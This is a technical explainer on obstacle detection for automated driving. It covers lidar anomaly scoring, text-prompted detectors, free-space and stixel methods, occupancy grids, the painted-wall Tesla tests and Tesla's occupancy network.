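Newer methods use artificial examples to train the network to recognise anomalies. For photographs, researchers often cut objects out of COCO images and paste them into street scenes. This works badly with lidar, because the number of points on an object depends on its distance and on what stands in front of it, so a pasted object looks wrong.

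Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, create examples of anomalies from LiDAR points on the road. Their software picks a random patch of these points with a radius of 25 to 75 centimetres, pulls the points together and lifts them by 25 to 75 centimetres. It then labels the resulting compact lump on the road as an anomaly.

The network then has two logits per class, one for evidence that a point belongs to the class and one for evidence that it is an anomaly. The anomaly score, called relative energy, compares the totals:

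ΔE(x) = log(Σ exp(anomaly logits) / Σ exp(class logits))

The score is zero when the two totals are equal and about −2.2 when the classes account for 90% of the combined total and the anomaly side for 10%. On the validation recordings, average precision was 10.68% with the artificial lumps and 1.52% when the researchers instead used unlabelled points from the training data as anomalies.

Neural Distribution Prior, from largely the same team, addresses class imbalance. Lidar datasets contain vastly more points on roads and buildings than on bicycles, so a network's confidence depends partly on how common a class is. The method learns the usual pattern of logits for each class and multiplies each point's anomaly score by a weight that reflects how well the point matches those patterns. It also gives the artificial lumps more varied, irregular shapes.

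The table shows results on STU's hidden test set, in per cent. The void classifier is a baseline that treats unlabelled training points as an extra class.

| Method | AUROC | Ordinary points flagged at 95% recall | Average precision | Objects found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.51 | 82.37 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| Rejected by all | 66.38 | 100.00 | 0.81 | 24.04 |
| Maximum logit | 84.53 | 81.49 | 0.95 | 26.14 |
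| Void classifier | 85.99 | 78.60 | 3.92 | 17.64 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 | 16.75 |
| Relative Energy Learning (November 2025) | 96.26 | 21.69 | 10.17 | 33.98 |
| Neural Distribution Prior (April 2026) | 99.26 | 3.30 | 61.31 | 25.58 |

In the scan with 30 anomalous points, the ensemble would flag about 58,000 ordinary points at 95% recall, compared with 21,700 for Relative Energy Learning and 3,300 for Neural Distribution Prior. Li and colleagues describe their 2026 result as more than ten times the previous best average precision, using the ensemble's 5.17% as the baseline. The 2026 result is about six times the average precision of their own 2025 method.

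The last column of the table shows that Neural Distribution Prior found only about a quarter of the objects, fewer than Relative Energy Learning and slightly fewer than the plain maximum logit, but it raised far fewer false alarms than either. The published object scores imply that for every 100 real objects in the scans, Relative Energy Learning finds 34 and raises about 450 false alarms, while Neural Distribution Prior finds 26 and raises about 38. The maximum logit raises over 2,000.

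The method found few objects partly because the matching rule is strict and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the method draws imprecise boundaries. The tests also treat each scan separately, whereas a car could combine several scans of the same object. But the method found 50.50% of objects in the validation recordings, twice the share in the hidden test, so its performance varies considerably between sets of roads and objects.

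The choice of artificial examples made a big difference. Training only on unlabelled objects, such as bins and parking meters, gave an average precision of 2.09% on the validation recordings. Training only on the artificial lumps gave 67.10%, and the full method, which treats the unlabelled objects as uncertain examples, reached 74.24%. A lump of raised road represents protruding objects better than unfamiliar objects, so the network may have learned to detect protrusion at least as much as unfamiliarity. If so, the best of these anomaly detectors owes much of its success to detecting changes in the shape of the road surface, and comparatively little to recognising objects outside its class list.

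Adding detection of unfamiliar objects need not make a network much worse at segmenting the listed classes. With Neural Distribution Prior, the network scored 52.37 on a standard measure of segmentation quality for those classes, compared with 52.73 without it. The void classifier cut that score to 26.96.

### Replacing the list with a text prompt

An open-vocabulary model takes an image and a text prompt, such as "mattress" or "object on the street", and draws boxes around whatever matches, so it doesn't need a fixed class list. This works because it was trained on large collections of images with text, which cover far more kinds of object than a driving dataset.

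There are two main designs. In a late-interaction model such as YOLO-World, one network turns each image region into a list of numbers, and another turns each phrase into a list of the same length. During training, matching regions and phrases move closer together. At run time, the model scores each pair by similarity, typically the cosine of the angle between the two lists, v for the region and t for the text:

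s = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The score is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. An early-fusion model such as Grounding DINO mixes the text into the image features before it locates objects, so the prompt influences which regions it selects as well as how it labels them.

On photographs of lost cargo, a text-prompted detector can miss far fewer objects than a closed-set detector. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 179 Lost and Found images, each with one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. At a low score threshold, Faster R-CNN missed 142 of the 179 objects, while Grounding DINO with the prompt "object" missed 25. Grounding DINO also drew 1,888 boxes that did not match the labelled object, more than ten per image. Some of these probably contained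 parked cars and other real things, since "object" is a broad prompt.

### Why open-vocabulary models still miss objects

The wording of the prompt strongly affects how many objects a model misses. In tests by Mütze and colleagues, Grounding DINO missed 25 objects with the prompt "object", 61 with "obstacle on the street" and 79 with "something on the street". YOLO-World missed 157 with "object" and 46 with "object on the street". A person would regard most of these phrases as nearly equivalent, and no prompt was best for every model.

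An object's position also affected detection, apparently more than its type did. The researchers used an image generator to insert thousands of random objects at different places on the road. Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in certain parts of a scene and reliably found them in others, even when every inserted object was a robot. These blind spots varied with the scene, the prompt and the model, so an engineer couldn't map them once and correct for them. The inserted objects were not fully realistic, but scenes that caused misses with them also tended to cause misses with the real objects.

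Some failures happen before the software matches text to a region. *Learning Object-Language Alignments for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2022) describes a training image in which the software proposed no candidate region for a "TV character", so it paired the words with the wrong part of the picture. ViLD, an early open-vocabulary detector from *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation* (2021), most often failed by missing objects, such as a lift car. It less often misnamed them, as when it labelled half a waffle iron as a calculator.

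*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* reports that adding more and more classes does not solve the problem of unknown objects and makes the models worse at their ordinary task. A very long prompt listing every object that could fall off a lorry would therefore probably not work. Even the right name may not be enough. In *TriO*, Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found that text-prompted models struggled with STU's objects when given their exact names.

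Open-vocabulary detectors can also report a prompted object that is absent from the image. In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) gave Grounding DINO a picture of a golden retriever and the prompt "tractor", and it labelled the dog as a tractor with high confidence. Standard benchmarks hide this error because nearly all of their images contain at least one of the prompted objects.

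The cause is the step in early-fusion models that mixes text and image. Each part of the image takes in a weighted blend of the words in the prompt, and the weights must add up to 1. If "tractor" is the only word, every part of the image takes in some "tractor", because there is no option for "none of the above". The model also proposes a box around the dog because a dog is an object, then labels the box "tractor" because no other name is available. If the picture contains grass, adding "grass" to the prompt usually removes the false tractor.

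This is mainly a problem of false alarms. Engineers can suppress them only by raising the threshold, which also discards correct detections. One version of LLMDet, a recent early-fusion model, had an average precision of 46.6% in the usual test on everyday photographs. When Ruis and colleagues raised its threshold until it produced only 0.05 false boxes per prompt on images without the object, its average precision fell to 12.5%.

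The setting matters for driving because nearly every image from a car's camera shows a lane without debris. If the rate were the same on the road, 0.05 false boxes per image would still produce one every two seconds for each prompt, at ten images a second. Many of those boxes would surround real objects, such as a car in the next lane labelled "mattress", and a tracker would remove some of the others.

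Ruis and colleagues found a partial fix that needs no retraining. They added meaningless entries to the prompt, which absorb the weight that would otherwise go to "tractor", and discarded any box that matched one of them. This raised LLMDet's average precision at the stricter threshold from 12.5% to 34.9%. Late-interaction models hardly have the problem. OV-DINO, for example, fell only from 34.9% to 31.6%.

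### Unfamiliar things that are harmless, and familiar things in the lane

Even a perfect anomaly score would not measure whether an unfamiliar thing is solid or in the car's way. A new mural on an underpass wall may look like nothing in the training data, but a car can drive past it safely. Li and colleagues note that their 2025 method flags roadside rubbish bins, which are unfamiliar to the network but unlikely to endanger the car. A planner that braked for every unfamiliar thing would brake for both.

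The opposite case, in which a hazard looks familiar, is more dangerous. A tyre lying in the lane may get a low anomaly score because tyres are visible on every passing car. An overturned truck could also score low if its wheels and cab still look enough like a truck. The anomaly score would then add nothing, whether the object detector had reported the truck or missed it.

STU cannot measure this kind of failure, because its makers chose objects that do not appear in the training data. They also excluded anything in the "debris" category of nuScenes, another driving dataset. This keeps familiar objects out of the test, but it also leaves out some of the debris that drivers are most likely to meet.

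In tests by Mütze and colleagues, Grounding DINO's average precision was 55% with the prompt "object" and 5% with "obstacle on the street", even though the second prompt specifies where the object is and that it blocks the way. Whether something is an obstacle depends on its height, its solidity and its position relative to the car's path, and a model that matches words to the appearance of image regions measures none of these directly.

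## Free space: marking where the car can drive

Software can also find obstacles indirectly, by working out where the road ahead is clear and treating the rest as blocked. Free space is the road surface a car can drive on without hitting anything. *Effects of Ground Manifold Modelling* (2019) describes it as the region the car could safely drive into over, for example, the next few seconds. An overturned truck, a sofa and a parked car all end the free space where they meet the road, so a planner can stop the car short of them without identifying them.

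The change affects how software uses a network's probabilities. In the earlier worked example, the software discarded an overturned truck because no single class reached the threshold. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) describes a system from the carmaker Daimler that labels each pixel as free space, unexpected obstacle or background. Background covers everything from the sky to ordinary cars. The software scores a possible obstacle by adding its probabilities for unexpected obstacle and background. If its pixels average 0.3 for unexpected obstacle, 0.4 for background and 0.3 for free space, the score is 0.7, even though no single label exceeds 0.4. Ramos and colleagues added the two probabilities because annotators had often labelled pedestrians as background, and the system would otherwise have missed them.

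Free space is the area that is physically clear, which can differ from the area where the car is allowed to drive. An empty oncoming lane is free space, but a car should not normally enter it. The car is allowed in its own lane even when a ladder is lying across it. A planner therefore needs both the lane markings and the free space.

Levi, Garnett and Fetaya point out in *StixelNet* that researchers use "free space" both for finding the nearest obstacle in each direction and for marking the road surface. A flat grass verge counts as free space under the first definition but not the second, which matters when a car has to swerve.

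### Height above the road

The older methods rely on geometry. Two cameras mounted side by side see a nearby point in slightly different positions, and the shift between the two images, called the disparity, gets smaller with distance. If the cameras are b metres apart, the focal length is f pixels and the disparity is d pixels, the distance is:

z = b f / d

*The Stixel World* (Badino, Franke and Pfeiffer, 2009) used cameras 0.35 metres apart with a focal length of 830 pixels. With this setup, a point with a disparity of 10.4 pixels is about 28 metres away.

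The software then fits a surface to the points that seem to belong to the road and calculates how far the other points rise above it. For a flat road and a level camera at height H, a point that appears r pixel rows below the horizon has this height:

h = H − r z / f

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 830 pixels is 1.2 metres above the road, and a point 30 metres away appears 20 rows below the horizon. The point's height above the road is 1.2 − (20 × 30) / 830, or about 0.48 metres. A road point at the same distance would appear 33 rows below the horizon. Software with a threshold of 20 centimetres would flag the point as an obstacle, whether it belonged to a truck or a refrigerator. Lidar measures positions directly, so the software only has to fit a surface to the road and compare the height of each point with it.

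The threshold cannot be very low, because the fitted surface is never exact. A plane tilted by half a degree is off by 44 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. If the plane is too low there, empty road appears 44 centimetres high and the car may brake unnecessarily. If it is too high, an object has to be about 64 centimetres tall to exceed the 20-centimetre threshold.

Real roads also rise, dip and slope towards the gutter. Badino and colleagues therefore fitted a flexible curved surface instead of a plane. Ramos and colleagues compared how well a road-like plane and an upright plane fitted each of many small patches of the image.

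Many lidar methods delete every point close to the fitted ground and group the remaining points into objects, which loses low objects. With a 20-centimetre threshold, a plank 10 centimetres high disappears along with the road. Only the top 5 centimetres of a 25-centimetre box remain, and at a distance that strip may not contain a single lidar point. Nekrasov and colleagues write that ground removal is often sensitive to the chosen settings and misses many smaller objects. A lower threshold would keep the plank, but also bumps in the road and errors in the fit. Ground removal would not have hidden the trucks in Taiwan and Fontana, which were far taller than these thresholds.

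### Stixels

A stereo camera can produce half a million distance measurements per image. Badino and colleagues condensed them into upright rectangles standing on the road, which they called stixels. With stixels 5 pixels wide, an image 640 pixels wide needs only 128 of them.

The software first enters the measurements that lie above the road into a grid, with one column for each column of the image and one cell for each step in disparity. In each column, it searches outwards from the car until it reaches an occupied cell, and marks the space between the car and that cell as free. It ignores anything further back, so a building behind a guardrail cannot make the free space seem to extend past the rail.

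The software chooses the boundary for all columns together. It adds a penalty when the boundary jumps in distance between neighbouring columns or departs from the position predicted from the previous image, then picks the boundary with the lowest total score. This suppresses isolated errors, though strong smoothing could also erase a narrow obstacle. Badino and colleagues report that their system still captured thin objects such as reflector posts.

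A second pass finds the top of each obstacle. The software then combines the hundreds of measurements inside each stixel to estimate its distance more accurately. For a truck 28 metres ahead, combining the measurements reduced the expected error from about 0.54 metres for a single measurement to below 0.1 metres. The team tested the method for days in a demonstrator vehicle on city streets, highways and country roads. They published example images but no count of missed obstacles.

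The original 2009 method assumes that obstacles touch the ground and keeps only the nearest one in each column. *Towards a Global Optimal Multi-Layer Stixel Representation of Dense 3D Data* (Pfeiffer and Franke, 2011) removed the second restriction by allowing several objects at different distances in one column. The original method also treats a cell as empty until measurements indicate otherwise. If the stereo software fails to measure an obstacle, the column stays open and the planner gets no warning, just as when a detector draws no box.

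### Learning free space from one camera

In 2015, Levi and colleagues replaced the stereo pair with a single camera and a neural network called StixelNet. The network takes in a strip of the image 24 pixels wide and 370 high. For each of 50 vertical positions in the strip, it outputs the probability that the nearest obstacle meets the ground there. Another program then combines the results from all the strips into a consistent boundary, which can still make large jumps at the edges of objects.

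The pseudo-labels used for training are computed from lidar. The distance to the road increases from row to row up each column of the image, then stops increasing at the foot of an upright obstacle. The software marks that row as the obstacle's position. Nobody has to name the obstacle, so a shopping cart gets the same kind of label as a car. The procedure gave reliable labels for only about a quarter of the columns, but still produced 331,000 training examples.

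On test images, StixelNet scored 0.87 out of 1 for boundary accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the researchers' own version of the stereo method. The test covers image columns from ordinary drives, so it provides little evidence of how well either method handles rare obstacles.

*Real-time category-based and general obstacle detection for autonomous driving* (Garnett, Silberstein and colleagues, 2017) combined this approach with a detector for vehicles, pedestrians and cycles. The two tasks shared most of their computation, and the combined network took 33 milliseconds per image, only 6 more than the detector alone.

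Its automatic labels missed low obstacles, however, because the labelling software removed the ground plane and ignored anything less than 20 centimetres high. If a low plank lay in front of a parked car, the software would put the boundary of the free space at the foot of the car, and training would teach the network to treat the plank as free space. A detector learns to ignore an unlabelled mattress in much the same way.

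Road segmentation instead labels every pixel "road" or "not road". It can mark several separate areas of road, whereas the column method stops at the first boundary. Levi and colleagues found that their column method missed the opposite carriageway entirely in one scene. Segmentation also reverses the usual assumption more fully than stixels do, because a pixel must resemble road to count as clear.

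But an unlisted object can look like the road in the network's training images. Grey cardboard or a strip of tyre on worn tarmac may resemble the "road" examples more closely than anything labelled "not road". The surroundings can make this worse, because a small dark patch surrounded by road is a shadow or a repair in most training images, and the network may learn to label such patches as road. The lidar network that labelled an armchair as "road" made the same error with a different kind of data.

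Ramos and colleagues included labelled images of small obstacles in the training data, so their network learned that a small, odd-looking area surrounded by road is often an obstacle. The stereo method alone could detect very small obstacles only within 40 metres. The combined system detected over 90% of obstacles at distances of up to 50 metres, in a test that included objects only 5 centimetres high. However, the training and test images both came from the Lost and Found collection, so performance on other roads could be worse.

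The network may also make the opposite mistake and fail to label an unfamiliar road surface as road. A planner acting on that result would stop on a clear road. Ramos and colleagues describe an earlier method that learned to reconstruct the appearance of the road and flagged whatever differed from the reconstruction. It had trouble with roads unlike those in its training images.

### Use by suppliers and carmakers

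In 2015, Levi and colleagues wrote that Daimler's commercial stereo system was good at detecting general obstacles, while single-camera systems such as those from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology, usually looked for specific types of object. Suppliers soon added free-space detection to single-camera systems. The chipmaker NVIDIA offered developers a free-space network in its *Free-Space Detection Sample (FreeSpaceNet)* (2017), and Mobileye (2018) listed "Semantic Free Space" among the features it was launching that year.

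NVIDIA's *Freespace Detection Sample (OpenRoadNet)* describes a later version, which draws a boundary across the image from left to right and labels each pixel on it as vehicle, pedestrian, curb or other. An object outside the named classes can therefore be labelled "other" and still limit the free space. By default, the sample program reports distances only up to 50 metres, less than a car needs to stop from 110 km/h. NVIDIA warns that the network is less accurate in darkness and rain, may do worse outside the United States and performs poorly on unpaved ground.

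Mobileye's *Engines Powering L2+ to L4* (2020) separates the paths a car can follow from the boundaries of the drivable area. The boundaries include free space to the sides and general objects or debris ahead. Several programs overlap, so that one may catch what another misses:

- Pixel-level segmentation picks up very small visible parts of road users and also helps to find general objects.
- Parallax Net estimates how far things rise above the local road surface from the way they move between images.
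- VIDAR, short for "visual lidar", computes distances from several overlapping cameras. Mobileye uses it partly for loads that stick out behind a vehicle and hang above the road.

The presentation gives no detection rates for any of these, but it shows that Mobileye considered neither a class list nor a road segmenter sufficient. NVIDIA also developed a radar version, *NVRadarNet* (2022), which detects moving obstacles and free space from the accumulated data of several radars.

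In June 2022, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla's Autopilot team said that drawing free space on the camera image had many issues, according to Teslarati. *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (Stephen, 2022) lists several. Near the horizon, about two pixels determine the depth of a large area. With the camera in the height example, two pixel rows cover the road from 100 to about 125 metres away, so a tiny error in the boundary greatly changes the estimated distance to the obstacle. A flat map also cannot represent a hanging object with clear road beneath it.

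Tesla turned to a three-dimensional occupancy network. By 2023, its release notes, collected in Tessie's *Version 2023.7.30*, listed emergency braking for general obstacles that this network detected. *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar shift in research from flat to three-dimensional grids. A planner can still derive free space from a three-dimensional grid by finding road surface with enough empty space above it for the car.

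### Difficult obstacles

The table shows how a height test and a learned road segmenter would probably respond to several obstacles, judging by how each method works.

| Obstacle | Height above the road | Learned road segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overturned truck | Flags it, since it is tall and touches the road | Probably marks it as blocked, since little of it looks like road |
| Flat steel plate | Counts it as road, which is usually correct | May mark it as blocked because it doesn't look like tarmac |
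| Pipe sticking out behind a lorry | Flags it only if the sensors measure the pipe itself | Marks the road under the pipe as free |
| Hole | Misses it when the software registers only raised points | May mistake it for a shadow or a repair |
| Flood water | Sees a level surface, or gets no reliable measurements | May mistake it for wet road |
| Fresh concrete | Counts it as road | May count it as road |

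An overturned truck is the easiest of these obstacles for free-space methods to detect. A truck 2.5 metres high would cover about 21 pixel rows at 100 metres in images from Badino and colleagues' camera. Its plain roof would have little texture for stereo software to match between the two images, but Badino and colleagues report smooth distance estimates even on untextured parts of vehicles.

An overhanging load, such as a pipe sticking out from the back of a lorry, breaks the assumption that obstacles stand on the road. In a road segmentation, the free space extends under the pipe to the lorry's wheels, so the planner might drive the windscreen into the pipe. Stereo or lidar can measure the pipe, but a system that extends every raised point down to the ground would also treat an overhead sign as a wall. Badino and colleagues acknowledged that traffic signs and side mirrors violated their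 assumption, and planned to let the base of a stixel vary in height.

Holes are hard to detect from a distance because so little of them is visible. From a camera 1.2 metres above the road, the line of sight past a hole's near edge 20 metres away drops only 6 centimetres over the next metre. If the hole is a metre long, the camera sees only the top 6 centimetres of its far wall, which fills between two and three pixel rows. The height formula gives those points negative heights, so software could flag them if it checked for points below the road as well as above it. Badino and colleagues' grid registered only points above the road.

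Calm water reflects the sky and nearby buildings, and stereo software may match these reflections and calculate points far below the road. Lidar pulses that hit calm water at a shallow angle mostly bounce away from the car, which leaves gaps in the measurements. If the software treats these gaps as clear, the car may drive into a flood, and if it treats them as blocked, the car may stop for a puddle. Even a perfect measurement of the surface would not show how deep the water is.

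Fresh concrete is too soft to drive on, but it is level and grey like a finished road. The system can't reliably tell the two apart by shape or appearance, so it has to depend on cones, barriers or a map.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober published a test in which a Tesla drove into a wall painted to look like the road behind it. Unlike an overturned truck, the wall looked like clear road, so a segmenter that relied on appearance would probably mark the painted lane as free space. Stereo cameras or lidar could detect that the picture is on one upright surface. A single moving camera could in principle detect this too, because the parts of a real road move through the image at different rates as the car approaches.

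Rivard (2025) reports in *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* that Rober compared a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot with a Lexus RX carrying lidar. The Tesla avoided a pedestrian dummy whether it was still or moving. The Lexus did better in fog and heavy rain. According to Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla's own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*, the Tesla reached the wall at about 40 mph, and neither Autopilot nor emergency braking stopped it.

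Critics said that Autopilot appeared to be off in parts of the test and that Rober had used several takes (InsideEVs). Electrek replied that the footage shows Autopilot switching on before the wall and off again a fraction of a second before impact. Rober then posted raw footage and said that the system had disengaged 17 frames before the crash, with his feet off the pedals (The Express Tribune). At 30 frames a second, that would be just over half a second, or about 10 metres. The car needed roughly 20 metres to stop even under hard braking, so the late disengagement doesn't explain why it failed to brake earlier.

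Two other objections are stronger. Rober used basic Autopilot, not Full Self-Driving, so the result did not apply to Tesla's most advanced software. The lidar company Luminar had also equipped the Lexus, according to Futurism, and it promoted the video. Luminar's involvement is a reason to be cautious about the choice of tests, but it doesn't change what the Tesla did at the wall.

Kyle Paul, another YouTube creator, repeated the wall test on a closed course with Full Self-Driving switched on. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports that a Model Y with Tesla's older computer and version 12.5.4.2 of the software failed to detect the wall in several attempts, and the driver had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with the newer computer, better cameras and version 13 displayed the wall on its screen early and stopped every time. A camera-based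 system can therefore pass this test, but the vehicle, computer, cameras and software all differed, so the comparison cannot show which change made the Cybertruck stop. Neither video shows whether the cars that failed were relying on a map of free space, an occupancy network or something else.

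## Occupancy: predicting which space is filled

A free-space map is flat, so it cannot represent a pipe that sticks out 2 metres above the tarmac. An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels and records how likely each one is to contain something solid. The pipe fills a few voxels, and the ones beneath it stay empty. Robotics researchers developed the idea forty years ago for a robot with very poor sensors.

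### Sonar grids in the 1980s

Hans Moravec founded the Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. Its robots used a cheap sonar rangefinder that Polaroid had developed for autofocus cameras. The sensor measured the distance to an obstacle well, but its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo from 3 metres away could have come from anywhere on an arc about 1.6 metres long. The lab's solution "mapped locations rather than objects", according to the university's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*.

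The software divided the robot's surroundings into a flat grid of cells. After each echo, it strongly reduced the evidence for an obstacle in the wedge between the robot and the arc, because the sound had passed through that space. It also slightly increased the evidence in every cell along the arc, because any of them might have reflected the sound. Readings from other positions produced other arcs, and evidence built up where the arcs crossed.

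*High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (Moravec and Elfes, 1985) tested the method on a mobile robot called Neptune. The map labeled areas as probably occupied, probably unoccupied or unknown. The "unknown" label improves safety because a planner can slow the vehicle before it enters an area that has not been measured. Badino and colleagues' stereo grid had no such label and treated unmeasured cells as empty.

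The early software kept separate values for "occupied" and "empty" in each cell. Later versions usually store one probability p and update it through its log odds, L:

L = log(p / (1 − p))

L_new = L_old + log(r / (1 − r))

Here r is the probability of an obstacle given the new reading alone, and the cell starts at p = 0.5, where L is zero. A reading of 0.7 adds 0.85 to L. Two independent readings of 0.7 bring L to 1.69, or a probability of about 0.84, and a third raises the probability to about 0.93. A reading of 0.3 would then subtract 0.85 from L and return the probability to about 0.84.

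A grid therefore uses weak evidence that a detector would throw away. It adds up readings over time, so an obstacle that never gives a strong reading can still get a high probability.

The addition is valid only if the readings are independent. A stationary robot that measured the same misleading reflection three times would also reach 0.93, even though it had hardly more evidence than after one reading. *Mapping*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, notes that the robot also has to know its own position. Otherwise it adds evidence to the wrong cells.

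This calculation does not use object classes, so nobody has to list objects beforehand. An echo from a chair leg changes the grid in the same way as an echo from a wall. But the method needs a sensor that measures distance, which a single camera does not do.

### From camera images to filled voxels

An occupancy network learns from examples to turn sensor data into the probability that each part of a space is occupied. Some use lidar or radar, but most recent work relies on cameras.

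The network first processes each camera image separately. For every small patch, it calculates features, a list of numbers that summarise the patch's edges, texture and surroundings. Closed-set detectors begin the same way.

Next, the network transfers these features from the flat images into a common three-dimensional volume, often by a method called attention. Each location in the volume has a query, a list of numbers that encodes its position. The network compares the query with the image patches from all the cameras, gives each patch i a matching score sᵢ, and blends the patches' information vᵢ according to those scores:

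wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

F(x, y, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The weights wᵢ add to 1. If three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they contribute 67%, 24% and 9% of the features at that location. A truck that is half in one camera's view and half in another's therefore ends up in a single volume, so no later program has to join the halves. If a camera is badly calibrated, its half can still end up in the wrong place.

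Other networks work in the opposite direction, estimating a range of likely distances for each pixel and spreading its features along the line of sight accordingly. FB-OCC, which won an occupancy competition at a major computer vision conference in 2023, combines both methods, according to Shi and colleagues.

A single image patch is not enough to determine an object's distance, because every voxel along the same line of sight uses features from that patch. The network also needs overlapping cameras, learned knowledge of perspective, and past images. It stores features from recent moments and shifts them to allow for the car's own movement. A car travelling at 30 metres a second gets 3 metres closer to a stationary object ahead in a tenth of a second, which is seven or eight voxels if each is 40 centimetres wide. After the shift, features from successive moments tend to line up only at the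 correct distance. Past images may also show things that another vehicle has since hidden.

The network usually does this work at a coarse resolution and then refines the result. For each voxel, it can produce up to three outputs:

- the probability that something fills the voxel
- the flow, which is the speed and direction of whatever fills it
- in many designs, a class such as "vehicle" or "vegetation"

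Without the flow, the vehicle ahead on a highway would look like a stationary block, and the planner would brake for it. In the classic pipeline, speed comes from the tracker, so the software loses an object's speed whenever the detector misses the object or the tracker fails to match its boxes between frames. A network that predicts flow directly avoids both problems.

An occupancy network can also miss an object, because the planner treats a voxel as filled only above a chosen probability. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to divide its evidence among classes. If it has been trained to predict occupancy separately from class, it can give a shape's voxels a 95% probability of being filled even when it can't distinguish between a truck, a bus and a shed.

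The main drawback of occupancy prediction is the amount of computation it needs. A volume 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 voxels of 40 centimetres, or 5.12 million of 20 centimetres. More than 80% of the space around a car is air, so some designs identify voxels that look empty early on and skip them. Shi and colleagues report that driving systems usually limit occupancy prediction to a range of 40 to 70 metres, with voxels of 20 to 40 centimetres. They call long-range prediction under-explored and note that a truck on a highway needs a longer range than a car in a city.

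### Shapes that do not fit in a box

Occupancy also describes irregular shapes better than a bounding box does. *Scene as Occupancy* (Sima, Tong et al., 2023) gives the examples of a construction vehicle with a crane arm and a truck with a gas pipe sticking out behind it. The box around the construction vehicle covers only its main body, so the planner has no information about the arm.

Making the box larger marks empty space as filled. Suppose a pipe 20 centimetres thick sticks out 3 metres behind a lorry that is 2.5 metres wide and 3.5 metres high. Extending the box to include the pipe adds about 26 cubic metres, nearly all of it air. This does little harm behind a lorry, where the car stops 3 metres earlier. But if a crane arm reaches high over the next lane, the larger box blocks that lane down to the ground, even if a car could safely pass underneath. An occupancy map would represent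 the pipe as a row of about eight 40-centimetre voxels and the space around it as empty.

A box also has a fixed shape, but some vehicles bend. Shi and colleagues list two-section trailers and overturned vehicles among the obstacles that often defeat object detectors. An expert in the Wall Street Journal's video called the truck in the Fontana crash an overturned double trailer, which would make it both. Shi and colleagues also cite MotionNet, a lidar network that detected disabled people on the road even though it had no category for them and did not classify them as pedestrians.

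Sima and colleagues built OccNet, a camera network that starts with a flat map seen from above and recovers the height in stages. Each voxel draws on only a few nearby points to keep the computation manageable. To test whether occupancy helps a planner, they converted OccNet's voxels into a flat map of filled and empty cells, did the same with three-dimensional boxes, and gave both maps to the same kind of planner. Planning from occupancy reduced the collision rate by 15% to 58%, depending on the comparison, relative to planning from boxes or from a map segmented directly from above.

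The gain likely came from better outlines and from walls, barriers and other background that boxes leave out. It did not come from knowing what a car could drive under, because the conversion removed all information about height. The test provides little evidence about unlisted objects, since the researchers assigned every filled voxel in their data to one of 16 classes.

### Tesla's presentations in 2022

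Tesla did the most to popularise occupancy networks for cars. Ashok Elluswamy presented the company's version at a workshop on 20 June 2022, and Tesla gave more detail on 30 September at its AI Day, a recruitment event for engineers. The description below is Tesla's own account of its system. Elluswamy showed videos in the June talk but gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

Tesla first tried to handle general obstacles by marking each pixel of the camera image as drivable or not. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* described this method's problems near the horizon and with hanging objects, and the faults of a second method, in which a network estimates a distance for every pixel. The resulting images looked good, but when the software converted them into points in space, straight walls came out wavy, and the errors grew with distance. Each camera produced its own set of distances,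 which were hard to merge. The second method also could not represent anything hidden behind another object.

Distance estimates were particularly poor at the edges of objects, where they changed gradually from the object's distance to that of whatever was behind it. If a van is 15 metres away and the wall behind it is 45 metres away, a pixel on the van's edge might get a distance of 30 metres, and the software would place a surface in the empty space between them.

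Tesla's occupancy network used eight 1.2-megapixel cameras, each recording 36 images a second, and no radar or lidar. It followed the steps described above, using attention to combine the camera views and drawing on features from several past moments. Elluswamy said it ran in 10 milliseconds on the car's computer, or up to 100 times a second, faster than the cameras deliver images. He attributed this speed partly to the volume's nearly uniform resolution. In an image, by contrast, most pixels cover nearby road and very few cover the distance, where a fast car needs them.

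Tesla's team originally intended the occupancy network only for stationary things such as walls and trees, because a separate network already handled vehicles and pedestrians. The problem with this division became clear with a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The other network classified it as a truck while it was moving, but no longer classified it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. An occupancy network limited to stationary things might have been trained to leave out the truck too, in which case neither network would have detected it. Tesla therefore made the occupancy network cover everything solid, whether or not it could move.

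Elluswamy gave similar examples with people. A mannequin can look like a pedestrian, and a crouching pedestrian can look like a pile of rubbish from a distance. He argued that the car doesn't need to identify the object to avoid hitting it. Another video showed an odd-looking vehicle crossing the car's path. The object network could not classify it, but the occupancy network marked its space as filled and moving.

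The June talk also described a second, much smaller network that uses the occupancy map and the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration to estimate the probability that the car can avoid a collision within, for example, the next two seconds. According to Elluswamy, each estimate takes a few microseconds, whereas a full search through the possible manoeuvres could take minutes. He demonstrated the network in a simulation with a driver who pressed the accelerator and never steered. The software braked and steered the car away from a wall, then let it drive through a narrow gap.

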